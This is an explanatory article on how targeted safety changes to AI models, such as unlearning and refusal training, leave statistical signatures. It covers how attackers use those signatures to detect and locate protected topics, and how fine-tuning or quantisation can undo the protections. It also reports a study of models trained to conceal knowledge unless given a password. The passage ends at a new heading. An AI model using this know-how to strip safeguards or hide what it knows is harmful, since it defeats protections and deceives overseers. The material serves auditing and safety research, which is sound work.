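# Finding and removing targeted safety changes in AI models through their output statistics

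## What a targeted safety change is and what an attacker can observe

Companies and researchers often change an AI model after its main training so that it behaves differently only on chosen inputs. They may want to remove a chatbot's knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible, or stop an image classifier from classifying one person's photograph. Such a change is a targeted modification. The inputs, facts or topics it covers are its protected inputs, and the data on which the model's behavior should stay the same is the retain set. Much of the research comes from machine unlearning, which aims to change a trained model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen data or knowledge. Researchers in that field call the protected inputs the forget set.

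Outsiders can question a modified model and measure its answers. If the answers differ measurably from those of a comparable unmodified model, the difference is a signature of the modification. An auditor might use this signature to check that a company did what it promised, but an attacker might use it to learn what the company wanted to protect. The attacker's use is an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

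### Logits, confidence and entropy

An image classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, say four possible diagnoses for a photograph of skin. A language model makes the same kind of choice again and again: its list is a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens (words and pieces of words), and each choice adds one token to the text. Either way, the network first computes a raw score for every option. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total, which makes the results add up to 1:

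pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i and n is the number of options. If the four diagnoses have logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 10 to all four logits leaves every probability unchanged.

Confidence is the probability of the top answer, the largest pᵢ, which is 0.83 in this case. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all the options:

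H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n options are equally likely. For four diagnoses the maximum is 2 bits, and the example has 0.86. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but two models with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, one model might give two diagnoses 0.5 each, while another gives one diagnosis 0.5 and splits the rest equally among the other three. Someone who sees only the top probability cannot distinguish these models, because both have a confidence of 0.5, even though the first has an entropy of 1 bit and the second about 1.8.

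### Examples of targeted modifications

In one kind of targeted safety change, a developer makes a classifier uncertain about certain people's images. *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a story about a skin-disease classifier that anyone can download. A person posts a photo of a harmless birthmark to a health forum, and a compression error distorts the file. A health insurer scrapes the forum, runs the distorted image through the classifier, which labels it melanoma with high confidence, and denies the person cover. Masking the classifier's answer would not help, because anyone who has the model can remove the mask. Unlearning the photo would not help much either, because a model that never saw it would probably still label it the same way, based on what it learned from the other images.

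So Ashiq and colleagues train the classifier further on two goals at once:

total penalty = θ × (unevenness on protected images) + (1 − θ) × (error on the retain set)

The weight θ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the terms. "Unevenness" is the distance between the model's probabilities and a flat distribution, so the first term pushes entropy on the protected images towards its maximum. On several image-recognition benchmarks, the method made the model at least three times as uncertain about those images as before, by the paper's measure, and reduced accuracy elsewhere only slightly.

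Removing hazardous knowledge requires a broader change, because the developer wants a whole subject gone. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, then applied an unlearning method to open models. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. But scores also dropped a lot on ordinary virology and computer security, which the developers would rather have kept.

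Full success is hard to define here. For a known set of training records, the standard is a model retrained from scratch without the protected data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as retraining would, across all the randomness of training, so matching answers on a list of test questions is not enough. But knowledge about viruses may come from records that nobody has identified, in which case nobody can build the retrained model to compare with.

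The most familiar targeted modification is training a model to refuse a topic. In 2024 Li and colleagues called refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use, but noted that attackers could get around it with specially built prompts. Xu and colleagues classify blocking an output as behavioural suppression, and warn that a refusal alone does not show that the model has lost its knowledge of the topic.

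Refusal is also easier for a casual user to notice than unlearning. A user who gets a refusal learns that the topic is protected, while an unlearned model that gives a wrong answer looks like one that never had the knowledge. Most published measurements of signatures concern unlearning and may not hold for refusal training.

### Membership inference

The standard tool for reading a signature comes from an older privacy problem called membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in a given data set, usually the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an item from the training set or a fresh one. The attacker has to say which kind of item it was given.

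There are two hypotheses, member and non-member. The attacker runs the item through the model and takes a score from the output. A common choice is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) still uses as its signal. Then the attacker asks how much more probable that score is under one hypothesis than under the other:

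likelihood ratio = p(score | member) / p(score | non-member)

A ratio above 1 favours membership. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that sets a threshold on this ratio catches at least as many members as any other test based on the same score with the same rate of false alarms. The attacker needs other models' scores to estimate the ratio, so Carlini and colleagues train "shadow models", some with the item and some without it, and fit a bell curve to the scores of each group.

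The same test works on protected inputs if "member" means "in the forget set". In an invented example, an observer suspects that someone has modified a four-category classifier as in the birthmark story, and uses entropy as the score. On comparable models, 40 per cent of protected photographs have an entropy above 1.9 bits, against 2 per cent of unprotected ones. If the observer tries one photograph and its entropy is above 1.9 bits, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20.

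The chance that a flagged photograph is protected depends on how many photographs are protected. If half of them are, the chance is 95 per cent. But if the developer protected only 100 photographs out of 100,000, the rule flags 40 protected photographs and 1,998 unprotected ones, so only about one flagged photograph in fifty is protected.

Carlini and colleagues argue for this reason that a good attack must catch members while keeping false alarms very rare, at 0.1 per cent or less. They tested a simple attack that guesses "member" whenever an image classifier's error on an item is low. It was right 60 per cent of the time in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, but only 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, on the 1 per cent of items it rated most likely to be members. Even a high average accuracy doesn't show how well an attack would work on a real model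 with few protected inputs.

Any classifier, modified or not, will have low confidence on blurred photographs, so an attacker who uses a single threshold for every item will mistake them for protected ones. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that setting a separate threshold for each item greatly improves membership inference, and shadow models make that possible.

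### Levels of access

How much of this an attacker can do depends on what the developer exposes.

| Access | What the observer has | What the observer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's written answers | How often an answer recurs when the observer repeats a question |
| Text with probabilities | Answers, plus probabilities for some or all options | Confidence directly; entropy exactly only if the list is complete |
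| Two versions | Outputs from before and after the change | The difference between the two on the same input |
| Full weights | The model itself | All of its probabilities, activations and gradients, and its response to further training |

Access to a model's weights reveals more than access to its output probabilities, since anyone who has the weights can compute the probabilities, and probabilities reveal more than text alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets out this order and compares an auditor without the weights to someone who may crash-test a car but not open it up. If a model samples its answers at random, an observer who sees only text can still estimate the probability of "melanoma" by repeating the prompt and counting how often that answer appears. The estimate improves slowly. With a true value of 0.83, it is still typically off by about four percentage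 points after a hundred repetitions.

Researchers call access through inputs and outputs "black-box" and access to the weights "white-box", but they draw the line in different places. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts probabilities in a middle "grey-box" level. Li and colleagues (2024) assumed that any user of a hosted model would get its logits along with its text. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "black-box" alone whether an attack needs probabilities.

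The 2024 assumption is now less reliable. Hosted services that expose probabilities usually return log-probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a 2025 guide covering Gemini 2.5 Flash, defines a log-probability as the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token. The Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities, according to the reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Microsoft lists log-probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models (those that work through intermediate steps before answering) on its cloud service. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a documentation page on using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

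OpenAI's own service provides log-probabilities less consistently. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got them from several GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off, but on some of those models the request failed when they also asked for alternatives to the chosen token. The chosen token's probability alone is not enough to compute entropy. An attack that needs the full distribution can now target fewer hosted models than in 2024, and it is best suited to open-weight models.

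An attacker with any of the other levels of access may also have the advantage of seeing two versions of a model, such as two sets of text answers or two sets of weights. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* studies attackers who have the logits from before and after unlearning, and gives open-weight models as an example. A developer who publishes a corrected model cannot recall copies of the old one that people have already downloaded.

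### Detection, location and removal

An attacker can try to find out whether anyone modified the model (detection), which inputs the change covers (location), and whether the change can be undone (removal). Removal here means removing the protection, although unlearning researchers often use the word for removing the knowledge, which is close to the opposite.

An attacker may be able to tell that a model has been changed without learning what was changed. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect whether a language model had gone through unlearning. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time, even on prompts unrelated to the unlearned material, and in some tests it needed only the model's text. A trace that appears in answers about unrelated subjects is good evidence that someone altered the model, but it does not identify what they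 altered. Chen and colleagues warn that detection could lead to reverse-engineering the forgotten information, but that is a further step that needs its own evidence.

Anyone who correctly locates a protected input has also detected that the model was changed. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested four unlearning methods on 258 models and identified items in the forget set with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They stress that this can work even when the model has no retrievable knowledge left, so an attacker may learn exactly which person or topic a developer protected without getting any information about it from the model.

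Whether locating the protected content is harmful in itself depends on what the protection was for. Deepak and colleagues count it as a privacy risk because it can expose sensitive training data and the developer's internal policies. Ashiq and colleagues explicitly say it is not a violation in their setting, where the insurer may work out that the birthmark photo is protected as long as it gets no diagnosis.

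Removal may need neither of the others. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), reviewing earlier work, says that further training can often bring unlearned knowledge back and that much of the information may remain in the weights. Such training targets the unlearned knowledge, so the attacker has to know roughly what to look for. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods also fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, a routine way to save memory. Even someone who only wanted to fit the model on a cheaper machine could therefore undo the protection without knowing it was there.

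## How protections change the model's outputs

Developers usually make a targeted modification by training the model a little further to keep its answers the same on the retain set and change them on the protected inputs. Methods differ in how they change the answers on protected inputs. Training a model to be unsure affects its outputs differently from training that only lowers the probability of the right answer, so a test that detects one may miss the other.

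### A ten-class example

Machine-learning software usually computes entropy with natural logarithms, which gives nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes, the maximum entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The table compares three invented outputs from such a classifier. In each one, the model spreads the probability left after its top answer evenly over the other nine classes.

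| Output | Top probability | Each of the other nine | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training picture | 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary unseen picture | 0.60 | 0.044 | 1.55 |
| Uniform output | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

For the unseen picture, the top answer contributes −0.60 ln 0.60 = 0.306 and the other nine together contribute 1.245, which makes 1.55.

Suppose the developer wants to protect the memorised picture. The model's output for it has an entropy of 0.08 nats, which would have to rise to about 1.55 for the picture to look like one the model has never seen. If the developer trains the model to give a uniform output, the entropy rises to 2.30, and the picture stands out because the model is more uncertain about it than about new pictures. An attacker can then look for protected pictures by their high entropy, just as they could look for training pictures by their low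 entropy.

Real unseen pictures vary around 1.55 nats, and a blurred one might reach 2. A gap between averages therefore doesn't show how many protected pictures an attacker could pick out.

### Training towards uniform outputs

The method of Ashiq and colleagues, from the birthmark story, aims for the result in the last row of the table. They call this goal test-time privacy, meaning that nobody should be able to use a model's confident prediction about a person's corrupted data against that person.

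These protections use a uniform output because the developer knows that the photo is corrupted but not which prediction would do harm. An insurer might want "melanoma", while a lawyer defending a doctor against a malpractice claim might want "benign". Training the model to give a wrong answer would not solve this problem, because wrong answers can hurt people too. And if there are only two classes, anyone who knows that the answer is deliberately wrong can flip it to get the right one.

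The first section gave their objective in words. The penalty for unevenness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For K classes and a uniform target it simplifies:

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1/K)) = ln K − H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the model's output in nats. The full objective is then to minimise

θ × Σ [ln K − H(p)] + (1 − θ) × Σ [−ln p(correct class)]

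with the first sum over the protected images and the second over the retain set. Lowering the first term is the same thing as raising the entropy, so the signature is exactly what the developer trains for.

Setting all the weights in a network's last layer to zero always brings the first term to zero, but the network then gives a uniform output for every image and is useless. The second term prevents this. Ashiq and colleagues prove a limit on how far any probability can end up from uniform, but at the settings they use (θ = 0.75, ten classes and 50,000 retained images) it allows a deviation of about 277, when no probability can deviate by more than 0.9. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

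Those experiments use a measure called confidence distance:

confidence distance = max(0, top confidence − 1/K)

This measure is 0 for a uniform output. In the ten-class example, it is 0.89 for the memorised picture and 0.50 for the unseen one. A low value does not guarantee a flat output, since a model could split nearly all its probability among three or four classes. Ashiq and colleagues accept this limitation because an insurer would still have no confident prediction to cite.

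The main result comes from ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits. Protecting 100 images reduced their average confidence distance from 0.980 to 0.280. The starting figure cannot be right, because the measure has a maximum of 0.9 with ten classes. It may be the raw confidence, without the 0.1 subtracted. In that case, the true starting distance was 0.88, and the distance still fell slightly more than threefold.

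Accuracy fell only slightly. The paper's text gives the drop as 0.01 per cent on the retain set and 0.04 per cent on test images, but its table shows drops ten times as large, from 99.6 to 99.5 per cent and from 94.8 to 94.4 per cent. The same network lost more accuracy on harder data. Test accuracy fell from 95.2 to 90.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 78.3 to 65.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A vision transformer, a larger network of a different design, lost only 2.6 points on CIFAR-100, and its outputs came much closer to uniform, with a confidence distance of 0.074.

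The size of the signature also depends on how long the developer trains the model. When ResNet50 was trained on CIFAR-10 for longer, the distance fell to 0.131 after 30 passes through the data, then rose back to 0.665 after 100. Ashiq and colleagues explain that the two training goals push a large network's weights in conflicting directions. The uniformity goal has the stronger effect at first because the model starts out accurate and confident. Once accuracy has dropped enough, the other goal has the stronger effect and undoes much of the protection.

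In one SVHN run, the average distance after the change was 0.280 on protected images and 0.855 on unseen test images, which correspond to average top confidences of 0.38 and 0.955. These averages limit the average entropy, because an output's entropy is at least −ln of its top confidence and, for a given top confidence, is highest when the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. The average entropy was therefore at least 0.97 nats on the protected images and at most 0.28 nats on the unseen ones. The outputs for unseen images were much closer to those for memorised images than in the invented example, so the protected images stood out even more.

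The uncertainty is also mostly limited to the protected images. Ashiq and colleagues took the test image most similar to each protected one, pixel by pixel, and checked whether the model had become unsure about those too. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, the model stayed more confident about the similar images, with an average distance of 0.700 against 0.270 for the protected ones. This is good for ordinary users, who still get confident answers about them. But it also makes each protected image stand out, because the model is unsure about it and confident about images like it.

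The protected outputs still contain information about the original answer, so someone who ignores the confidence and takes the top answer does far better than chance. In a related set of SVHN runs, the modified model's top answer was right for 40 per cent of the protected images, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. On CIFAR-100, it was right for 48 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing.

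Ashiq and colleagues also tested attackers who have the model's weights and make tiny changes to a protected image to restore the model's confidence. The strongest attack restored some confidence, but often in a wrong answer. On SVHN it raised the distance from 0.289 to 0.640, and only 53 per cent of the answers were right. On CIFAR-100 it raised the distance from 0.298 to 0.468, and only 11 per cent were right.

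Ashiq and colleagues accept that their protection may be visible, and they say it is not an unlearning method. A model retrained without the SVHN images was almost as confident about them as the original, so a uniform output cannot be mistaken for a retrained model's.

### Random relabelling and the Streisand effect

Developers who want the model to look retrained have often used a simpler method, random relabelling. The developer gives each protected item a random wrong label and trains the model to predict it, minimising −ln p(wrong label). If there are ten classes and the developer draws a new wrong label on every pass, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives each of the nine wrong classes a probability of 1/9 and the right class zero. That output has an entropy of ln 9, or 2.20 nats, which is nearly as high as that of a uniform output. If the developer draws each label once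 and keeps it, a large enough model can memorise the wrong labels, and the entropy may fall towards zero.

*Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared random relabelling with full retraining. Each test removed one whole class, either one of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 or one of ten celebrities in a set of face photographs. The retrained model had no label for the missing class, so it put those pictures mostly in particular other classes, close to the border and with low confidence. As expected, its entropy on the removed class was clearly higher than the original model's. The randomly relabelled model's entropy was much higher still, so it had overshot in the same way as in the ten-class example.

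*Boundary Unlearning*'s own method, Boundary Shrink, gives each protected picture the label of the nearest wrong class instead of a random one. This brought the model's entropies closer to the retrained model's than random labels did, but the paper shows the comparison only in a plot and doesn't give the size of the gap. The paper also suggests that the relabelled model puts all the protected pictures into a single class, but high entropy isn't evidence of that.

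This kind of failure is the Streisand effect from the first section. Chen, Gao and colleagues take the idea from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, a 2020 paper by Aditya Golatkar, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto. That paper proposed Fisher Forgetting, which adds noise to the weights that matter most for the protected data.

Because of the Streisand effect, a membership inference attack on removed data can succeed too rarely as well as too often. Chen, Gao and colleagues ran such an attack on the removed class and recorded its success rate. A rate near 100 per cent means that the protected items still look like training data. A rate near 0 is also a warning, because the attack normally mistakes some unseen items for training data. If it labels every protected item a non-member, those items do not look like ordinary unseen ones either. The target is the rate that the attack gets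 on a retrained model.

By this standard Fisher Forgetting itself did badly. The attack's success rate against it was 0 on CIFAR-10, which *Boundary Unlearning* describes as a severe Streisand effect. Accuracy on the remaining training data also fell, from almost 100 per cent to 62. Random relabelling overshot on CIFAR-10, where the attack's success rate was also fairly low, but undershot on the face photographs, where the rate was high because the protected pictures still looked like training data.

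In *LoTUS*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for the removal of scattered images rather than whole classes. They again gave only a plot, showing the entropies of the protected, retained and test images for several models. In the original and retrained models, the protected and retained images had similar entropy distributions. After random relabelling, the retained images had unusually low entropy, which made them easy to tell apart from both the protected and test images.

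In *Boundary Unlearning*, the model's outputs were unusually uncertain for the protected items, while in *LoTUS* they were unusually certain for the retained items. The likely reason is that *Boundary Unlearning* trained only on the relabelled items, whereas *LoTUS* continued training on the whole training set, including the retained images with their correct labels. The *LoTUS* result is also harder for an attacker to use. The model's outputs for a protected image resemble those for an unseen one, so the attacker would need some other reason to think that the image was once in the training set.

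*LoTUS* is also the name of the paper's own method, which tries to raise entropy only as far as it should go. It trains a copy of the model to imitate a softened version of the original's outputs on the protected images. The softening divides the logits by a number called the temperature. In the earlier example with four diagnoses, a temperature of 2 brings the top confidence down from 0.83 to 0.58. The method sets the temperature τ from a gap in accuracy:

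τ = exp(α × [accuracy on protected images − original model's accuracy on unseen images])

With α = 2, the value that worked best in the paper, a gap of 0.35 gives a temperature of about 2. As the gap closes, the temperature returns to 1 and the softening stops. If the model's accuracy on the protected images drops too low, the temperature falls below 1, which sharpens the outputs. Softening doesn't change the model's top answer, so the method also adds random noise to the logits to change some of the answers.

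In the entropy plot, the protected and retained images had similar distributions after this treatment, as they did in the retrained model. Spartalis and colleagues also measured how far each model's probabilities on the protected images were from the retrained model's. When they removed 10 per cent of CIFAR-100 from ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, the probabilities after random relabelling were about three and a half times as far from the retrained model's as those after *LoTUS*.

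Two models with similar entropies can still differ in accuracy. In that experiment, the *LoTUS* model classified 81 per cent of the protected images correctly, compared with 57 per cent for the retrained model. Spartalis and colleagues see this as a benefit, because the model stays useful even on the images it was supposed to forget. But an attacker who knows the correct labels could treat the gap as a sign that the model had been changed, which a test based on entropy alone would miss.

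### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Ordinary training lowers the model's error on each example. Gradient ascent raises it on the protected ones, by changing the weights in the opposite direction:

maximise −ln p(correct answer)

The error grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero. The objective includes no stopping point and doesn't specify which other outputs should gain the lost probability.

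Training that lowers the correct answer's probability tends to shift that probability to the runner-up. If the logits could move freely, each step would lower the correct answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p(correct answer) and raise each wrong answer's logit in proportion to its own probability. With the four diagnoses at 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, and the first one correct, the runner-up's logit rises almost three times as fast as the third's. Entropy rises as the correct answer loses its lead, then falls as the runner-up takes over. The model may end up confident in a wrong answer, and an attacker looking for high entropy would miss it. In a real network the logits share weights and cannot move freely, so this is only a tendency.

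Confident mistakes can also reveal a protected item. Spartalis and colleagues, following earlier work by Vikram Chundawat and colleagues, give the example of a model that forgets a particular cat by classifying it as an aeroplane with high confidence. The model would get a perfect score on a forgetting test that only checks whether it still gives the right answer, but a model that had never seen that cat would probably still classify it as a cat.

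Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, puts a brake on gradient ascent. It compares the probability that the model now gives to a protected text with the probability it gave before the change. If r is the first divided by the second, the loss for that text is

(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Each training step then pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with a weight of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the weight. With β = 1, by the time the text is a hundred times less probable than before, the weight has fallen to about 0.02 and the pushing has almost stopped. With β close to 0 the brake disappears and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent.

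NPO's brake limits the damage to the rest of the model, but like gradient ascent, NPO only specifies which text should become less probable. The model may spread the freed probability over many continuations or move it all to one. The objective doesn't determine whether an NPO model will have high or low entropy on protected questions, so the entropy has to be measured.

### Representation misdirection

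Ashiq and colleagues leave text models to future work, but one popular way of removing hazardous knowledge from language models also seems to make their outputs less confident. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced this method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with the WMDP questions. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the text so far. RMU changes the representation at one layer rather than training on the model's answers, and all later layers then use the changed representation.

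Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the objective as

average over protected texts of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retained texts of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the modified model's representation of text x, h₀(x) is the original model's, and u is a fixed random direction that the developer picks. c sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The first term moves the representations of all protected texts towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were.

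If the training works, the later layers receive almost the same input whatever the protected question was. Dang and colleagues model that input as c·u plus a small random error and find that, to a first approximation, the logits follow a normal distribution centred on those the later layers produce from c·u alone. Because the question has almost no influence on the logits, the model's outputs on different protected questions should resemble one another, which suggests a signature other than entropy.

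Dang and colleagues gave 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security to Zephyr-7B, before and after RMU, and recorded the highest logit for each of the 30 tokens it generated in reply. After RMU these values were lower and more tightly bunched, which the researchers interpret as lower confidence.

The lower peak logit is consistent with a less confident model but does not prove that the model is less confident. If every logit fell by the same amount, the highest one would fall too, but the model's confidence would not change. Only attackers who have the logits themselves or the model's weights can see this signature, because log-probabilities from a hosted service do not reveal the absolute height of the logits.

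Test scores don't show how much entropy a model's answers have. In these experiments, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions to 28.8 per cent, close to guessing. A model would score about 25 per cent if it gave all four options equal probability, which is the highest possible entropy, or if it confidently picked the same letter every time, which is almost zero entropy.

The strength of the effect depends on c and on the layer. With a larger c, the representations of protected texts lined up more closely with u and scores on the hazardous questions fell further, but general knowledge declined too. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked well at layers 3 to 10 and poorly after that. Dang and colleagues found that in the later layers the representations were already longer than c, and the training failed to move them. Their adaptive version sets the target length for each text based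 on the length of its original representation. At layer 7 it lowered the biology score to 23.7 per cent, but also lowered the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU by a further 1.8 points.

### Refusal training

Refusal training goes the other way from most of these methods, because it teaches the model a particular answer. In its simplest form the developer writes refusals to a set of protected prompts and trains the model to reproduce them, one token at a time:

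minimise −[ln p(t₁ | prompt) + ln p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + …]

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the refusal. If most of the example refusals begin with the same few words, the model learns to give those words a high probability. Its entropy at the start of the answer should then be low, where the original model might have begun in many different ways. An attacker who searched for unusual uncertainty would miss this protection, although one who simply read the answer would not.

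Prompts at the edge of the protected topic may be the exception. A model that refuses such a prompt about half the time splits its first-token probability between a refusal and an ordinary answer, so its entropy could be higher on these prompts than on prompts well inside or well outside the topic. These are predictions from the objective, and none of the entropy comparisons above included a model trained to refuse.

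## Telling that a model has been modified

The signatures in the previous section appear when someone gives the model a protected input. An outsider usually doesn't know which inputs are protected and can't test every possible topic. Detection would be much easier if the change also affected the model's answers on other topics, which developers try to prevent by training on the retain set. Two research groups have tested whether this training works for language models. Both found that changing the weights usually still affects those other answers, though it is less clear how. One of the groups also found that when the protection is written into a hidden instruction instead of the weights, a text classifier can detect almost no such effect in large models.

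### Answers to unrelated questions

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen and colleagues looked for traces of RMU and NPO, two of the unlearning methods described above. They trained a classifier to tell whether a response came from the original model or its unlearned version. The training prompts came from WMDP and MMLU and covered both hazardous subjects and general knowledge. The researchers then tested the classifier on new prompts.

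One version of the classifier takes the model's text as input. Another takes the model's pre-logit activations, the numbers that the last layer produces just before the model computes its logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the activations also contain information about the tokens the model could have produced but didn't, which is missing from the text.

The original and unlearned models were easy to tell apart on questions about the protected subjects. The differences were much subtler on other questions, but detection accuracy still exceeded 90 per cent, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. These subtler differences were clearest in the activations, which only someone with the model's weights can read, so the 90 per cent figure does not show what a customer of a hosted service could achieve from text alone.

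Some "unrelated" prompts are closer to the protected subjects than others. MMLU includes questions on virology and computer security, where RMU is known to lower scores. Su, Shah and Le found in 2026 that the damage from unlearning was worst close to the forget set and weakened as the subject matter became more distant, but extended beyond the protected field. A model that has lost knowledge about viruses may therefore also answer history questions slightly differently.

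Slight differences can be enough, because they add up over a long answer. If an observer had the probabilities from both versions of a model, the evidence from a whole text would be the sum of the evidence from its tokens:

ln(likelihood ratio) = Σ ln [p(tᵢ | modified) / p(tᵢ | original)]

Suppose the original model gives two words equal probability and the modification shifts the split to 60–40. A single choice is weak evidence of which model made it. On average, each choice by the modified model adds 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.02 nats, to the sum of log-likelihood ratios. After 200 such choices the sum is about 4, or odds of 56 to 1 that the text came from the modified model. An outsider without the two models' probabilities can't do this calculation, but a classifier trained on enough examples may learn some of the same regularities.

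### Directions in the activations

Chen and colleagues also looked at where in the network the trace is. They recorded the activations for many prompts, subtracted the average, and used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique for finding the directions in which a set of data varies most. If a is one list of activations, ā is the average and v₁ is the direction of greatest variation, then

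score = (a − ā) · v₁

This reduces thousands of numbers to one score. If the scores from the original and unlearned models form two separate groups, unlearning has shifted the activations along that direction.

They did this with Yi-34B, a language model with 34 billion parameters, using only prompts unrelated to the forget set. After NPO, the final layer's activations showed a shift. After RMU, the shift was clear in the thirteenth layer but not in the final one. RMU works by changing the representation at one layer, so a trace in the middle of the network is not surprising, but it means that training on the retain set did not keep the representation of ordinary text completely unchanged.

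The final layer can hold a trace of unlearning even when its main direction shows no clear shift. In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers, and across prompts the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. If unlearning adds 3 to the second number, the first direction found by SVD will hardly show the change, because that direction follows the first number. But a classifier that uses the second number would be right about 93 per cent of the time. This may be why a trained classifier can detect RMU from the final layer even though a plot of that layer's main direction looks unremarkable. Chen and colleagues add that the trace changes nonlinearly as it passes through the later layers, so a simple shift in layer 13 may not be simple by the final layer.

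### Models that hide what they know

The other group started from the problem that a model might hide dangerous knowledge and an auditor may not know which topic to ask about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) built models that each refused or failed to answer questions about one harmless topic unless the user supplied a password. The topics were athletes, politicians, cities, wars and philosophy.

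The researchers built the concealment into the weights of some of these models by fine-tuning them with gradient ascent, or with rejection tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which both teach the model to refuse. Other models kept their original weights and received a hidden instruction not to discuss the topic. Companies that host models can add such instructions to every conversation without the user seeing them.

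Ashok and colleagues then asked each model to write short stories unrelated to the hidden topic. They retrained a small language model to classify each story, from its text alone, as coming from a concealing model or from the unaltered original. Half of the test stories came from each source, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| Where the concealment is | Models tested | Detector's training stories | Accuracy |
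|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-12B | From other models hiding other topics | Above 95% |
| Hidden instruction | The same three | From the model under test | At most 73% |
| Hidden instruction | The same three | From other models hiding other topics | No better than chance in most cases |
| Hidden instruction | Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-5 | From the model under test | 50% |

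The paper's summary figures are 98 per cent for concealment in the weights and 63 per cent for hidden instructions. The result for weights is impressive because both the model and the concealed topic were new to the detector. It is also the best evidence so far that training a model to refuse leaves a trace. The previous section had only a prediction of how refusal training changes a model's answers on protected prompts. Here the trace appeared in stories that involved no refusal, and the detector found it without probabilities.

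Unlike models with typical refusal training, each of these models had to learn both to refuse without the password and to answer with it. The developers of a commercial chatbot have no reason to teach it to answer when given a password.

People were less accurate than the classifier. Ten computer science graduate students studied labelled examples from a version of Llama3-8B that had been made to hide its knowledge of athletes, then judged ten new outputs for each kind of concealment. They were right 70 per cent of the time when the researchers had used DPO and 64 per cent when they had used a hidden instruction. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement, the students' agreement with one another was 21.5 for DPO and 3.4 for the instruction.

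The low agreement mostly reflects the low accuracy. If each student were independently right 70 per cent of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, the expected agreement would be only 16. The students noticed something in the DPO model's writing, but not reliably, so one person's verdict on one story is weak evidence. With so few outputs, the gap between 70 and 64 per cent could be due to chance.

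### Damage or a specific trace

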